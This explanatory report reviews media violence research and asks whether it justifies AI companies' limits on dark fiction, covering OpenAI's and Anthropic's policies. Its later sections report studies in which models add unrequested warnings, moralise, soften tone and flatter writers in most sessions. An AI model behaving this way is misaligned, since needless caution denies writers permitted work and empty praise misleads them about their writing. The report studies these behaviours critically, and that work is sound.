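# Media violence research and what it implies for AI rules on dark fiction

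## The question and how researchers measure aggression

Media violence research examines whether violent films, television and games make viewers and players more aggressive. Psychologists have run experiments on the question since the early 1960s and still dispute the answer. The dispute now matters to AI companies, which must decide how their models respond to requests for violent fiction. If a novelist asks for a scene in which a secret policeman tortures a prisoner, the model could write it, soften it or refuse. One reason to refuse is that some readers might treat other people worse after reading the scene.

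A separate worry is that a story may contain usable instruction, meaning information that would help someone carry out a harmful act in reality. A company can remove a working poison recipe from a thriller without holding any view about fiction. The thriller may still contain depiction, which means showing or describing a harmful act in a story, and a rule against depiction needs a different justification. In this report, dark fiction means invented stories, scenes or role play that depict violence, cruelty, despair, suicide or oppressive societies. A content restriction is any rule that makes a model refuse to write something, or soften, label or limit by age what it writes.

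### The argument for refusing

The case for a content restriction that appeals to readers' later behaviour has five premises:

1. Dark fiction causes aggression and does not merely accompany it.
2. The aggression that researchers have measured amounts to harm worth preventing.
3. The finding carries over to text written by or with an AI model.
4. The restriction reduces people's exposure to the harmful material.
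5. The gain outweighs what writers and readers lose.

If all five premises hold, the company has a good reason to refuse the novelist; otherwise, it needs a different one. Experiments can support premise 1 directly. Premise 2 is partly a judgement about what matters, since someone could accept every experiment in the field and still think that a slightly louder burst of noise in a laboratory doesn't justify keeping torture scenes from novelists. Premise 4 fails if readers find the same scene in a library or get it from another model. Premise 5 depends heavily on the type of restriction, because a flat refusal denies adult writers the scene, while an age limit affects them very little.

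Premise 1 could also be about outcomes other than aggression. Some people worry that dystopian stories make political violence seem justified, and others worry that readers imitate suicides in fiction. The same argument applies to these outcomes, although the evidence is of a different kind. For aggression, premises 1 and 2 both depend on what researchers have counted as aggression.

### Aggression and violence

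The psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman are among the best-known defenders of the view that violent media cause aggression. In *Human Aggression* (2002), they define aggression as behaviour directed at another person with the immediate intent to harm, by someone who believes that it will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. A punch meant to hurt someone is aggression even if it misses. A dentist who hurts a patient is not aggressive, because the dentist does not think the patient wants to avoid the treatment.

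Anderson and Bushman define violence as aggression that has extreme harm, such as death, as its goal. In their example, a child who pushes another child off a tricycle is being aggressive but not violent. Hamby (2017), in *On Defining Violence, and Why It Matters*, sorts the competing definitions into four groups and finds limitations in each. A workable definition close to Anderson and Bushman's is aggression meant to cause serious physical injury or death. Violence in this sense makes up a small part of what aggression studies measure.

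Critics of the research often point out that violent crime fell while violent entertainment spread. Chanelle Tarabay and Wayne Warburton answer them in *Anger, Aggression, and Violence*, an article for the International Society for Research on Aggression (ISRA). They mention some links to violence, but they write that the vast majority of the research concerns milder acts such as bullying, saying cruel things or sabotaging someone's relationships, so murder statistics "simply do not apply". This is a fair reply, but it also means that most of the research cannot count as evidence about murder. A company that relies on the research has to defend premise 2 with bullying and cruel remarks in mind.

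### The laboratory tests

No university will let volunteers beat each other up, so researchers have had to invent substitutes. The most famous is an inflated doll.

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961), in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, studied 36 boys and 36 girls, aged from three to nearly six, at Stanford University's nursery school. A third of the children watched an adult sit on a five-foot Bobo doll, punch its nose, hit it with a mallet, throw it in the air and kick it about, with remarks such as "Sock him in the nose". Another third sat with an adult who played quietly, and the rest saw no adult model. The experimenter then let each child start playing with attractive toys and took them away after about two minutes, so that every child was a little frustrated. The child then spent 20 minutes in another room, with a mallet and a smaller Bobo doll among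 the toys, while observers behind a one-way mirror scored what the child did in each five-second interval.

Boys who had watched a man attack the doll averaged 25.8 on copied physical aggression, compared with 2.0 for boys who had watched nobody. Girls who had watched a man attack it averaged 7.2, compared with 1.2 for girls who had watched nobody. The results for other kinds of aggression were much weaker. Children who had seen the attack did not punch the doll reliably more than other children, who often punch it anyway. They showed more hostile acts and remarks that they came up with themselves than children who had seen the quiet adult, but not reliably more than children who had seen nobody.

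The experiment is good evidence that small children copy particular acts they have just seen, but poor evidence about the novelist's readers, because the adult was a real person in the same room and there was no story. Hitting a doll is also not aggression by Anderson and Bushman's definition, since a doll has no wish to avoid being hit. A later version of the experiment used a filmed adult. The narration in *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, a clip from the textbook publisher Macmillan, defends the use of a doll by comparing it to testing how well bombardiers have learned their job with simulated targets instead of asking them to bomb San Francisco. The analogy is apt up to a point, since target practice shows that a crew can hit a city but not whether they would want to.

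The noise-blast test, formally the competitive reaction time task, at least gives the participant a human victim to believe in. McCarthy and Elson (2018), in *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*, describe how it usually works:

1. The participant hears that they are playing a reaction game over many rounds against another person, who typically does not exist.
2. Before each round the participant chooses how loud a burst of noise the opponent will hear on losing, and sometimes how long it will last.
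3. Both supposedly press a button as fast as they can when a signal appears.
4. The loser hears the noise that the winner chose. The researcher has usually fixed in advance who wins and what noise the participant receives.

Louder and longer noise blasts count as more aggression. In a typical media experiment, college students play a violent or non-violent game for 15 minutes before choosing the settings, according to Olson and Kutner (2015) in *Viewpoints and Flashpoints in the Study of Video Game Violence and Aggression*. *Regulating Anger under Stress via Cognitive Reappraisal and Sadness*, a study of anger rather than media, let participants choose no noise or a blast of 60 to 105 decibels lasting between half a second and five seconds. It describes the loudest blast, which is about as loud as a smoke alarm, as uncomfortable but not painful or harmful. Researchers often treat the setting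 before the first round as unprovoked aggression and the later ones as retaliation, as *Modulating Behavioural and Self-Reported Aggression with Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* explains.

Such a test is strong because the experimenter can randomly assign who plays the violent game. With enough participants, the two groups should be alike in temperament, upbringing and everything else, so a difference in the noise they send should come from the games. But the noise is hard to interpret. McCarthy and Elson imagine a participant who has just been insulted and would normally talk to the person about it. In the laboratory, the participant can only object by sending a blast. One very loud blast might be meant as a deterrent, and a string of quiet ones as an attempt to make peace, but the computer does not respond to either. Some participants may also guess what the study is about and behave as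 they think the experimenter wants. Anderson and Bushman think such guesses are more likely to make participants act less aggressively, because people who feel watched tend to hide undesirable behaviour.

Researchers have no standard way to turn the noise settings into a score, so they can choose among methods. They also disagree about whether any of the scores reflect real behavior. Olson and Kutner cite a 2009 study by Christopher Ferguson and Stephanie Rueda in which students' noise settings did not match measures of their aggressive personality or their violent acts. *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases* (2026), citing Warburton and Bushman, says the test agrees well with real-world aggression. One improvement is to use a real opponent. For *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict*, researchers had romantic partners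 play a partly rigged version face to face.

The hot-sauce test dates from 1999. Its four inventors wanted to avoid the ethical problems of electric shocks but still use an act that could cause "direct and unambiguous physical harm", in a passage that Martin Gardiner quotes in an article for the science-humour group Improbable Research. Participants believe that the study is about food preferences. The experimenter tells them that another participant dislikes spicy food and will have to eat everything in the cup, then asks them to pour the sauce. Researchers use the amount poured as the measure of aggression.

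The hot-sauce test has a clear advantage over the noise blast because it is not a contest. Violent games tend to be more competitive than non-violent ones, so a violent game might raise noise settings merely by putting people in a competitive mood. Paul Adachi and Teena Willoughby, whose work Olson and Kutner summarise, tested the effects of violence and competition separately. They found that violent content alone did not increase the amount of hot sauce, while competitive play did. But the hot-sauce test also has weaknesses. The victim is absent, and the experimenter has asked for the sauce. Small changes of wording can also give participants a motive other than malice. In *Positive Effects of Prosocial Cartoon Viewing on Aggression Among Children*, assistants asked each child to choose a level of hot sauce for a child in a picture and warned that otherwise the other child would choose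 a level for them, so a cautious child might well have chosen a high level.

McCarthy and Elson think people who send noise or pour sauce may well intend a little harm, which is enough for aggression, so they do not conclude that these tests are worthless. But they argue that the smallest harm that would be unmistakably aggressive is probably about the largest that a laboratory may permit. Experimenters can therefore study only the mildest aggression, and premise 2 needs an argument for extending their results to more serious aggression.

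### Questionnaires, parents, teachers and arrests

Outside the laboratory, the simplest method is to ask people about themselves. *Short-Term Effects of Competitive Video Games on Aggression* used the full Aggression Questionnaire alongside a hot sauce test. The questionnaire has 29 statements that people rate on a five-point scale. Sample statements from the short form are "I have threatened people I know" and "I have trouble controlling my temper". A questionnaire can cover years of real life and thousands of people at little cost, but it depends on honest answers and mixes actions with feelings. Threatening someone is an act, but a person may have trouble controlling their temper without ever affecting anyone else. Olson and Kutner object more generally to researchers treating aggressive thoughts, feelings and behaviour as equivalent.

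Surveys usually rely on self-report to measure exposure too. In one method that Olson and Kutner describe, children name three favourite games and rate how violent each one is. The researcher then multiplies each rating by how often the child remembers playing that game.

Parents, teachers and classmates can report on behaviour that a child would not admit to. Before the doll experiment, Bandura and colleagues matched their groups using an experimenter's and a nursery teacher's ratings of the children's physical aggression, verbal aggression, aggression towards objects and tendency to hold back. For the 51 children whom both adults rated, their scores agreed closely (a correlation of 0.89). Unlike noise-blast tests, these reports cover weeks of ordinary behaviour with real victims. But teachers see children only at school and parents see them mostly at home, and a parent who disapproves of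 a child's games may see aggression more readily. Studies that use these reports also usually have trouble establishing cause, since researchers can hardly assign children at random to years of violent television.

Arrest records are the closest measure of actual violence. The FBI's category of violent crime covers murder, aggravated assault, forcible rape and robbery, which are clearly harms worth preventing, so premise 2 is easy to satisfy. Premise 1 is much harder to satisfy because serious violence is rare, many offenders escape arrest, police practice changes over the decades, and arrest records don't include what the person watched. Researchers often end up comparing national crime figures with national sales of games or films, but this comparison doesn't show whether the offenders played or watched them.

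### Reading the numbers

Most findings in this field are expressed as a correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two things vary together on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means there is no straight-line relation, and 1 means that either one exactly predicts the other. The square of *r* is the share of variation the two have in common. For example, if hours of violent television and teachers' ratings of aggression correlate at *r* = 0.10 among a group of children, the square is 0.01, so television and aggression share 1% of their variation. By a common convention, 0.10 is a small correlation, 0.30 a medium one and 0.50 a large one.

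A correlation does not show which of two things caused the other, or whether a third caused both. Researchers try to deal with this by holding other factors fixed in the calculation, and then often report a standardised coefficient, β (beta). This is the number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) by which the outcome differs when exposure differs by one standard deviation. If β is 0.10 and the aggression scale has a standard deviation of 10 points, a child whose exposure is one standard deviation higher than another's scores on average one point higher, if the two children match on the factors held fixed. A factor that nobody measured can still account for the link. Experimenters, who compare two groups, often report *d* instead, which is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

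A meta-analysis pools many studies into one estimate. The analyst converts each result to a common scale and gives larger studies more weight. In one standard method for correlations, the weight is the number of participants minus three, so a study of 403 people counts four times as much as a study of 103. Pooling reduces chance error, but it cannot correct a flaw that all the studies share. It is also vulnerable to publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that do not. If twenty teams test a game that has no effect and only the two with striking results publish, the average of the published studies will be wrong however carefully it is calculated. Preregistration is a partial remedy. Researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they analyse the data, so they cannot quietly pick the most favourable measure afterwards.

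A longitudinal study measures the same people at two or more times. If children who play more violent games at ten are more aggressive at twelve, even after researchers adjust for their aggression at ten, the games are a more plausible cause than if a single survey had found the link. But lasting differences between children can still produce that pattern. Some researchers therefore test for a within-person effect, which is whether a child who plays these games more than they usually do later becomes more aggressive than they usually are.

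With these terms in hand it is possible to say how well laboratory tests match behaviour outside. Saleem, Anderson and Barlett (2015) acknowledge the criticism of the tests but hold that researchers have established their validity by several routes. Anderson and Bushman (1997), in *External Validity of "Trivial" Experiments*, make the case at length. They argue that nobody expects the particular setting to carry over, only the causal relation. Calling someone "pooh-pooh head" will enrage a five-year-old and not a 35-year-old, but insults provoke both. They then put the tests to an ingenious check. If laboratory aggression were meaningless, the things that go with aggression in ordinary life should fail to show up in the laboratory, and by and large they do show up:

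| What goes with aggression | Outside the laboratory | Inside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Being male (physical aggression) | *d* = 0.40 | *d* = 0.31 |
| Aggressive personality | *r* = 0.42 | *r* = 0.25 |
| Violent media | *d* = 0.42 | *d* = 0.87 |

This is evidence that the tests pick up something related to aggression, and critics who dismiss the noise blast have to explain it. The bottom row raises a difficulty for premise 2, however, because the media effect is about twice as large in the laboratory as outside. Converted to correlations, the two figures are roughly 0.40 and 0.21, or 16% of variation shared against 4%. So laboratory studies may get the direction of the effect right and still be a bad guide to its size. The agreement in direction also supports premise 1 less than it seems to, because, as Anderson and Bushman say, studies outside the laboratory tend to be weak evidence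 about cause.

### Three accounts of what violent media do

The General Aggression Model is Anderson and Bushman's attempt to combine several older theories. A person brings traits, beliefs and habits to a situation, and the situation adds provocations and cues, including violent media. Both affect behaviour through thoughts, feelings and bodily arousal. In the short term, someone who is already thinking aggressive thoughts and gets bumped in a crowded room is likely to take the bump as an attack, but may decide it was an accident if they have time and a reason to reconsider. In the long term, according to the model, repetition turns such reactions into habits. A child who has seen several thousand television disputes end with a gun learns a script for handling disputes and eventually develops a more aggressive personality. The model isn't limited to screens. Anderson and Bushman hold that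 even words for weapons prime aggressive thoughts, so the model favours premise 3 as well as premise 1. Some critics complain that no result could refute it.

A rival view is that temperament and family drive both aggression and taste in media. In Ferguson's version, the catalyst model, violence comes from inherited disposition and early experience with family and peers, and stress triggers particular acts. A violent person may copy the style of a crime from a film, but the film doesn't create the wish to commit it. If this is right, aggressive children would both like violent games and get into fights, so the two would correlate even if the games had no effect. In Olson and Kutner's survey of American adolescents, playing games rated for ages 17 and over initially correlated with bullying and physical fights. When they and Ferguson controlled for parental involvement, aggressive personality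 and stress, personality and stress still predicted bullying and physical aggression, but violent games did not. This result fits the catalyst model but is not decisive, because under the General Aggression Model an aggressive personality is partly a product of violent media, so controlling for personality may remove part of the effect being studied. Both theories could also be true, since aggressive children could choose violent games and become more aggressive by playing them.

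The catharsis theory holds that people who watch or play at violence vent their aggression and behave better afterwards, which would make dark fiction good for them. The idea goes back to ancient Greece, and Sigmund Freud and Josef Breuer revived it as a treatment for hysteria, in which patients got rid of a repressed emotion by expressing it. The evidence is against catharsis, though many players believe in it. Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021), in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, offer an explanation of this belief. They asked habitual players to fill in questionnaires before and after each gaming session for two weeks. Players were in a better mood after playing, and the better their mood, the more they believed that violent games reduce aggression, regardless of how aggressive they actually felt. In the first of the two studies, violent games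 tended to be followed by more aggressive feelings, and in the second, the violence of the game made no difference. Catharsis predicts neither result, so it is a poor argument for letting the novelist have the torture scene. The evidence against catharsis does not establish premise 1 either, because violent fiction could leave people's aggression roughly unchanged.

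## What AI companies' rules on dark fiction restrict

A company that accepted premise 1 would still have to decide what to forbid. A novelist who asks a model for a torture scene could run into several different rules, and the studies of aggression matter much more to some of them than to others. Content restrictions fall into seven kinds:

| Restriction | Example request | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
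| Ban on a theme | "Write a story about a school shooting." | Refuses, however mild the story would be |
| Limit on graphic detail | "Describe exactly what the secret policeman does to the prisoner." | Writes the scene but leaves out the wounds |
| Limit on usable instruction | "Have the chemist explain how she makes the poison, with quantities." | Lets her make the poison but omits the recipe |
| Special rule for a subject | "Write the leaflet my character hands out for a real terrorist group." | Applies a stricter rule than it would to other violent scenes |
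| Rule for minors | A 15-year-old asks to act out a knife fight. | Refuses, though it would play along with an adult |
| Warning or softened tone | "Write a revenge story in which nobody regrets anything." | Writes the story but adds a warning or a remorseful ending |
| Response to signs of real intent | "Write a story where I shoot my manager. I'm doing it on Friday." | Stops writing and responds to the threat |

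A single request can fall under several of these restrictions, but each restriction needs its own justification. A ban on a theme makes sense only if the theme itself does harm, so it depends heavily on premises 1 to 3, whereas a limit on usable instruction does not depend on them. The response to a threat depends on what one user has written, so evidence about the average reader is hardly relevant.

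### OpenAI's rules for adults

OpenAI (2025) sets out its rules in the *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version gives each rule a level of authority. Users and outside developers cannot override rules at the top two levels, "root" and "system", but OpenAI can vary a system rule for a particular product or age group. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later revisions. The first, in December 2025, added principles for under-18s. The second, in August 2026, was mostly about teenagers' relationships with chatbots and how models handle false premises. Neither summary mentions a change to the adult rules on gore, extremism or self-harm.

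The only theme OpenAI completely prohibits is sexual content involving minors, which its models must never produce, in fiction or otherwise. OpenAI also tells its models not to avoid a topic merely because it is sensitive or controversial. So its rules do not ban torture, massacres or police states as themes in fiction.

Under the OpenAI rule closest to the novelist's scene, the model should not produce extreme gore, erotica, or depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. A torture scene in a serious novel seems to qualify as artistic, but the section on gore does not define "extreme" or specify how much a user must explain before the context counts as artistic. In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, and the model should write one without the explicit parts. By analogy,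 someone who asks for gore with no context would probably get a milder scene rather than a refusal.

OpenAI gives no reason for the rule in that section and cites no research on readers. Its general goals for the whole document include preventing serious harm to users and others, and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". Either goal could explain the limit on gore. A company that limits gore to protect its reputation needs evidence about customers, journalists and courts rather than premise 1.

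OpenAI has also treated the limit as provisional. Its comment on the rule notes that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", and that the company is looking for ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. According to TechSpot, chief executive Sam Altman announced an adult mode for ChatGPT in October 2025, with erotica for verified adults, and planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. By late March 2026 OpenAI had put it on indefinite hold and, TechSpot reports, was refocusing on other products. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before it decides. The planned research would provide some evidence about how content affects users, but it concerns sex and attachment rather than violence.

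TechSpot also describes Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, as having looser guardrails than ChatGPT. This weakens premise 4, since an adult can try Grok if ChatGPT refuses a request.

OpenAI uses similar reasoning in an exception for text that users supply. If the novelist pastes in a gory scene, the model may translate it, summarise it or correct its grammar, even if it would refuse to write the scene from scratch. It may not add new forbidden material or refine dangerous details. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so the extra risk is minimal. The same argument would count against refusing to write a scene much like those in any bookshop, but OpenAI does not apply it there.

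OpenAI is much stricter about usable instructions. The model must not give detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful acts, on the grounds that such information could harm people or property. In OpenAI's example, the model may give a general overview of methamphetamine and its dangers, but not a recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations. The rule has no exception for informational or historical purposes, and it still applies if the material is put into code, another language or verse. In another example, a user asks for the steps for mailing someone anthrax in iambic pentameter, and the model should refuse in iambic pentameter. This limits writers little, since a poisoning scene can work well without the right quantities.

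Under OpenAI's rule on extremism, the model must not create content that praises, endorses or aids extremist agendas that promote violence, though it may discuss them critically or factually in contexts such as news, history and education. This is a root rule, and unlike the gore rule it has no stated artistic exception. OpenAI's main example is a request for a pamphlet to convince young people to join the terrorist group ISIS. The model should refuse to write the pamphlet, even with a disclaimer, but can offer to explain how such pamphlets work. In the sample refusal, the model calls the pamphlet "harmful and unsafe", but OpenAI cites no studies of how propaganda affects readers.

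OpenAI's extremism rule leaves it unclear whether a model may write a persuasive speech for a terrorist leader in a novel. Elsewhere OpenAI tells its models to help with role play and creative work without imposing an objective point of view, and it approves of a model arguing that Stalin was a good leader if a user asks for that. These permissions have lower authority, so the extremism rule would override them in a conflict. But a character can praise a cause that the author detests, and OpenAI does not explain when such a speech counts as praise. One sensible reading would allow a speech that belongs to its story and forbid a leaflet that someone could print and hand out unchanged, which would make the rule close to a limit on usable instruction.

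OpenAI also has a specific rule on suicide and self-harm, which the model must not encourage or enable. The examples in this section all involve users who may be at risk themselves, and none is about a suicide in a story. When a user asks for painless ways to die, the model should decline, respond with sympathy and suggest a crisis line. In a subtler example, a user who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, and simply naming a shop would break the rule. A writer therefore seems free to ask for a suicide scene, provided that it does not explain a method and nothing suggests that the writer is in danger. OpenAI does not mention the usual worry about such stories, which is that readers may imitate them.

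OpenAI illustrates its rule on harmful intent with the example of a spherical bomb. If a user asks for the volume of one with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it. If the user wants help building the bomb and needs the volume to know how much explosive to buy, the model should refuse. Refusing can't prevent much, because the formula is in school textbooks. OpenAI's stated reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the act, which is an objection to complicity rather than to consequences. When a user's intent is unclear, the model should usually assume the best and comply. It should never question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse, so novelists should not have to prove their occupation.

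### Rules for teenagers

OpenAI restricts much more for users aged 13 to 17. Under principles added in December 2025, the model should refuse violent or sexualised immersive role play with them, according to OpenAI's release notes. Fox News reports that this applies even when the role play is not graphic. Taken literally, the rule could stop a 15-year-old from fighting goblins in a fantasy game narrated by the model. The same teenager could presumably still ask for a story in which a knight fights goblins, so the rule seems to treat acting out violence as worse than reading about it.

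The stated basis for these rules is expert advice. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the company's approach as "grounded in developmental science" and reports that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, but it names no study of violent content. It quotes Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, who recommends a more protective approach for younger users. His scientific argument is that children and adolescents need human interaction for their development. This may be a good reason to limit their time with chatbots, but it applies equally to dark and cheerful stories.

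In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of its chatbot for this age group. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it has safeguards on violence and graphic content by default. The company cites research on learning to support its study features, such as evidence that students remember more when they retrieve information than when they passively review it. It cites no comparable research for the limits on violence. OpenAI has also begun to publish tests of how well its models meet its standards for under-18s, including on violence. These tests can show that a model withholds violent material from teenagers, which is part of premise 4, but not that any teenager treats other people better as a result.

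On another page about teenagers, OpenAI says it aims to reduce exposure to content that "may not be appropriate" for them. Many parents would accept this aim without any evidence about aggression. They might keep a torture scene from a 13-year-old because it would be frightening, or because they think childhood should be free of such things. These are respectable reasons, but they don't depend on how the scene affects later behaviour, and presenting them as findings of developmental science would be misleading.

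OpenAI's rules for teenagers also affect some adults, because the company has to estimate users' ages. In December 2025 it said that anyone whose age was uncertain would get the under-18 version by default, and that adults would have a way to verify their age. A novelist mistaken for a teenager would lose violent role play until they verified their age. This is a minor inconvenience compared with a refusal that nobody can appeal, although some adults will dislike having to prove their age to a chatbot company.

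### Anthropic and cruelty to models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its *Usage Policy* is intended to stop people from using its products "to create or contribute to real-world harm". This purpose easily covers limits on usable instruction, but it covers limits on depiction only if depictions lead to harm outside the story, which is the claim made in premises 1 and 2.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, starting on 12 November. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded an update to the Usage Policy the same month. *Can AI "feel" pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover dark creative themes, ordinary frustration or research. A user who has Claude play the prisoner in a torture scene should therefore not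 be breaking the rule.

This ban is meant to protect Anthropic's models, not readers. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. The exemption for dark creative themes is important because a cruel line in role play can be identical to one addressed to the model. Without the exemption, the ban could easily have restricted fiction.

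### What models do in practice

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so written rules are an imperfect guide to what users encounter. To measure how models actually behave, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books in February 2026, which produced 40,800 responses. Half of the books came from the American Library Association's records of challenges, which are formal requests to remove a book from a school or library or to restrict access to it. The other half had no recorded challenge and matched the first half in period and genre. The researchers used software to search the responses for refusals and for cautionary phrases such as "mature content". People checked a tenth of the responses by hand and agreed with the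 software 94% of the time.

The models almost never refused. There were 30 refusals in all (0.07%), of which 27 concerned challenged books. Warnings were far more common:

| Model | Refusals (of 6,800) | Warnings, challenged books | Warnings, other books | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 37.7% | 29.3% | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 46.3% | 36.3% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 47.9% | 32.6% | 15.3 |
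| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 41.5% | 30.1% | 11.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7 | 42.0% | 32.6% | 9.4 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 1 | 51.9% | 39.1% | 12.8 |

Yu and colleagues also counted hedging phrases such as "depends on", which were about three points more common for challenged books. They conclude that companies have moved from refusals to warnings, and that Chinese and American models have converged on this approach.

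The refusal figures are convincing, but the warning figures are harder to interpret. The largest gap, 19 points, came when the models had to explain, for a library catalogue, why people had challenged the book. A truthful answer will often mention explicit content, so the software may have counted correct answers as warnings. The gap was only 2.7 points when the models summarised the plot, and 13.5 points when a parent asked whether to let a 14-year-old read the book. Many people would want a model to be more careful in that last case, and a parent who has asked for advice has little reason to object to a warning.

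Yu and colleagues also argue that the models exaggerate the link between challenged books and sex. They estimate that about 65% of the challenged books contain sexual content, yet 87.5% of the responses about those books mention it. But 44.5% of the responses about the other books also mention sexual content, though only about 5% of those books contain it. The difference between the two groups is therefore smaller in the responses (43 points) than in the books (about 60 points). So the models seem to bring up sex too often whether or not a book has been challenged, perhaps sometimes to reassure the user that it contains none.

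For dark fiction, the study is mainly useful as evidence that models don't avoid discussing grim books. The challenged set included *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Handmaid's Tale* and *Beloved*. The study is much weaker evidence about violence, because people had challenged these books over sex, LGBTQ+ themes, race, politics or religion. Responses mentioned violence less often for the challenged books (76%) than for the others (86%), which included classics full of war and revolution. Discussing a famous novel is also much easier to permit than writing a new scene, so a model that explains the torture in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* might still refuse the novelist's request.

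The models have also changed. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the same month the researchers collected the models' responses, though developers could still use it. By July, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and Google have released newer models too. The percentages for particular models are therefore mostly of historical interest, but models from six companies all rarely refused, so the general pattern is less likely to have depended on one version.

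In a much smaller study of writing itself, *Lighting Up or Dimming Down*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) held 24 co-writing sessions with one Google model, gemini-3-flash-preview. They paired each of four forms (folktale, poem, children's book and novel) with each of six topics. Three topics were sensitive (a serial killer, a narcissist and a virus) and three were harmless, such as making breakfast. In each session they used set phrases to provoke five bad habits in the model. The three authors then decided by majority vote whether each habit had appeared.

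They tested for moralising by telling the model that the hero should realise that lying was the only way to save the day. It added an unrequested moral lesson or comment in 6 of the 24 sessions (25%). They also tested for what they call tone policing, which means softening strong emotion or discouraging a negative tone, by asking for a character's dialogue in slang. The model policed tone in 5 sessions (20.8%), including half of the folktales. Slang is an odd test of this, because a model that tidies up slang might still be willing to write a bleak or brutal scene. The novelist can therefore learn very little from the result about whether the torture scene would come back softened.

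Surprisingly, the model moralised in only 1 of the 12 sessions on sensitive topics (8%), compared with 5 of the 12 on harmless ones (42%). Li and colleagues suggest that it writes more briefly and cautiously about sensitive subjects, which leaves less room for moralising. But with so few sessions, if the topic made no difference, the six moralising sessions would still split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time by chance. The judges also agreed only moderately about what counted as moralising. The model's most common fault was flattery, which appeared in 22 of the 24 sessions, including every session on a sensitive topic, so a novelist writing a torture scene with it would have had more reason to worry about empty praise than about a lecture.

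## The rival meta-analyses and how far they disagree

Researchers have tested premise 1, that dark fiction causes aggression, mostly with video games, and several teams have pooled the results. Craig Anderson led one of the two best-known meta-analyses, and Christopher Ferguson wrote the other. Anderson's team concluded that violent games make people more aggressive, while Ferguson concluded that games have a minimal influence on children. Their results are closer than these conclusions suggest. Anderson's team found a correlation of about 0.15 between games and aggression, which means the two shared about 2% of their variation. Ferguson found a correlation of 0.06, or about 0.4% shared variation.

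### Anderson's estimate and the first objections

*Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (Anderson and colleagues, 2010) pooled Eastern and Western studies with more than 130,000 participants. It examined aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, bodily arousal, empathy and helpfulness. It applied stricter quality standards than earlier meta-analyses and included longitudinal studies for every outcome except arousal. It concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggressive behaviour.

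The team also sorted studies by whether they followed "best practices". *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses* explains that one requirement was for the comparison group to play a game without considerable violence. This is sensible, because an experiment that compares two violent games can't show much about violence. But researchers disagree about which games are violent, so the sorting takes judgement. If one team considers a cartoon game violent because the hero squashes his enemies, it may reject a study that another team would keep.

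Tobias Greitemeyer and Dirk Mügge reached a similar conclusion in *Video games do affect social outcomes* (2014). They pooled 98 studies with 36,965 participants and found that violent games increase aggression, while prosocial games, in which players help other characters, have the opposite effects. This is evidence that content matters, because if games merely excited people, violent and prosocial ones should affect them in much the same way.

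In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Ferguson and Kilburn (2010) objected that many of the studies in Anderson's analysis had little to do with serious aggression and that the unpublished ones seemed to be a biased sample. They also thought that Anderson's team had paid too little attention to unstandardised measures of aggression and had relied on raw correlations when better-controlled estimates were available. They expected these flaws to inflate the result, but considered even the final figure of 0.15 weak.

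The complaint about serious aggression is an objection to premise 2. Unstandardised measures are a bigger problem for premise 1, because a researcher may choose whichever way of scoring the noise blasts shows an effect. Including unpublished studies is a standard remedy for publication bias, but it only works if the ones included are a fair sample of all unpublished studies.

Brad Bushman, Hannah Rothstein and Anderson replied the same year in *Much Ado About Something*, whose subtitle calls the objections "a School of Red Herring". Anderson and colleagues had in fact used statistical controls, which they described as conservative. They had also argued that a small effect can matter if it accumulates, many people are exposed or the consequences are severe. That is true in general, but it assumes that the small effect is real, which Ferguson and Kilburn doubted.

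### Ferguson's estimate and the argument over controls

Ferguson (2015), in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?*, pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents. He left out college students, the usual participants in this research, because he thought studies of them gave little evidence about harm to minors. Playing video games correlated at 0.06 with aggression, 0.04 with reduced helpfulness, 0.04 with depressive symptoms and 0.03 with attention problems. The correlation with worse school performance was practically zero. OpenAI's rules against violent role play cover some of the same age group, so anyone who defends those rules as a way to prevent aggression needs to address these figures.

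Ferguson's estimate is lower than Anderson's partly because of how he handled other factors. Boys, for example, tend to play more violent games than girls and also get into more fights, so games and fighting would correlate even if neither affected the other. A partial correlation removes the part of a link that another factor accounts for. Suppose that violent games correlate at 0.20 with aggression, and that being a boy correlates at 0.40 with violent games and at 0.20 with aggression. The partial correlation between games and aggression is then:

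(0.20 − 0.40 × 0.20) ÷ √[(1 − 0.40²) × (1 − 0.20²)] ≈ 0.13

About a third of the original correlation has disappeared. Controlling for family conflict or earlier aggression might reduce it further.

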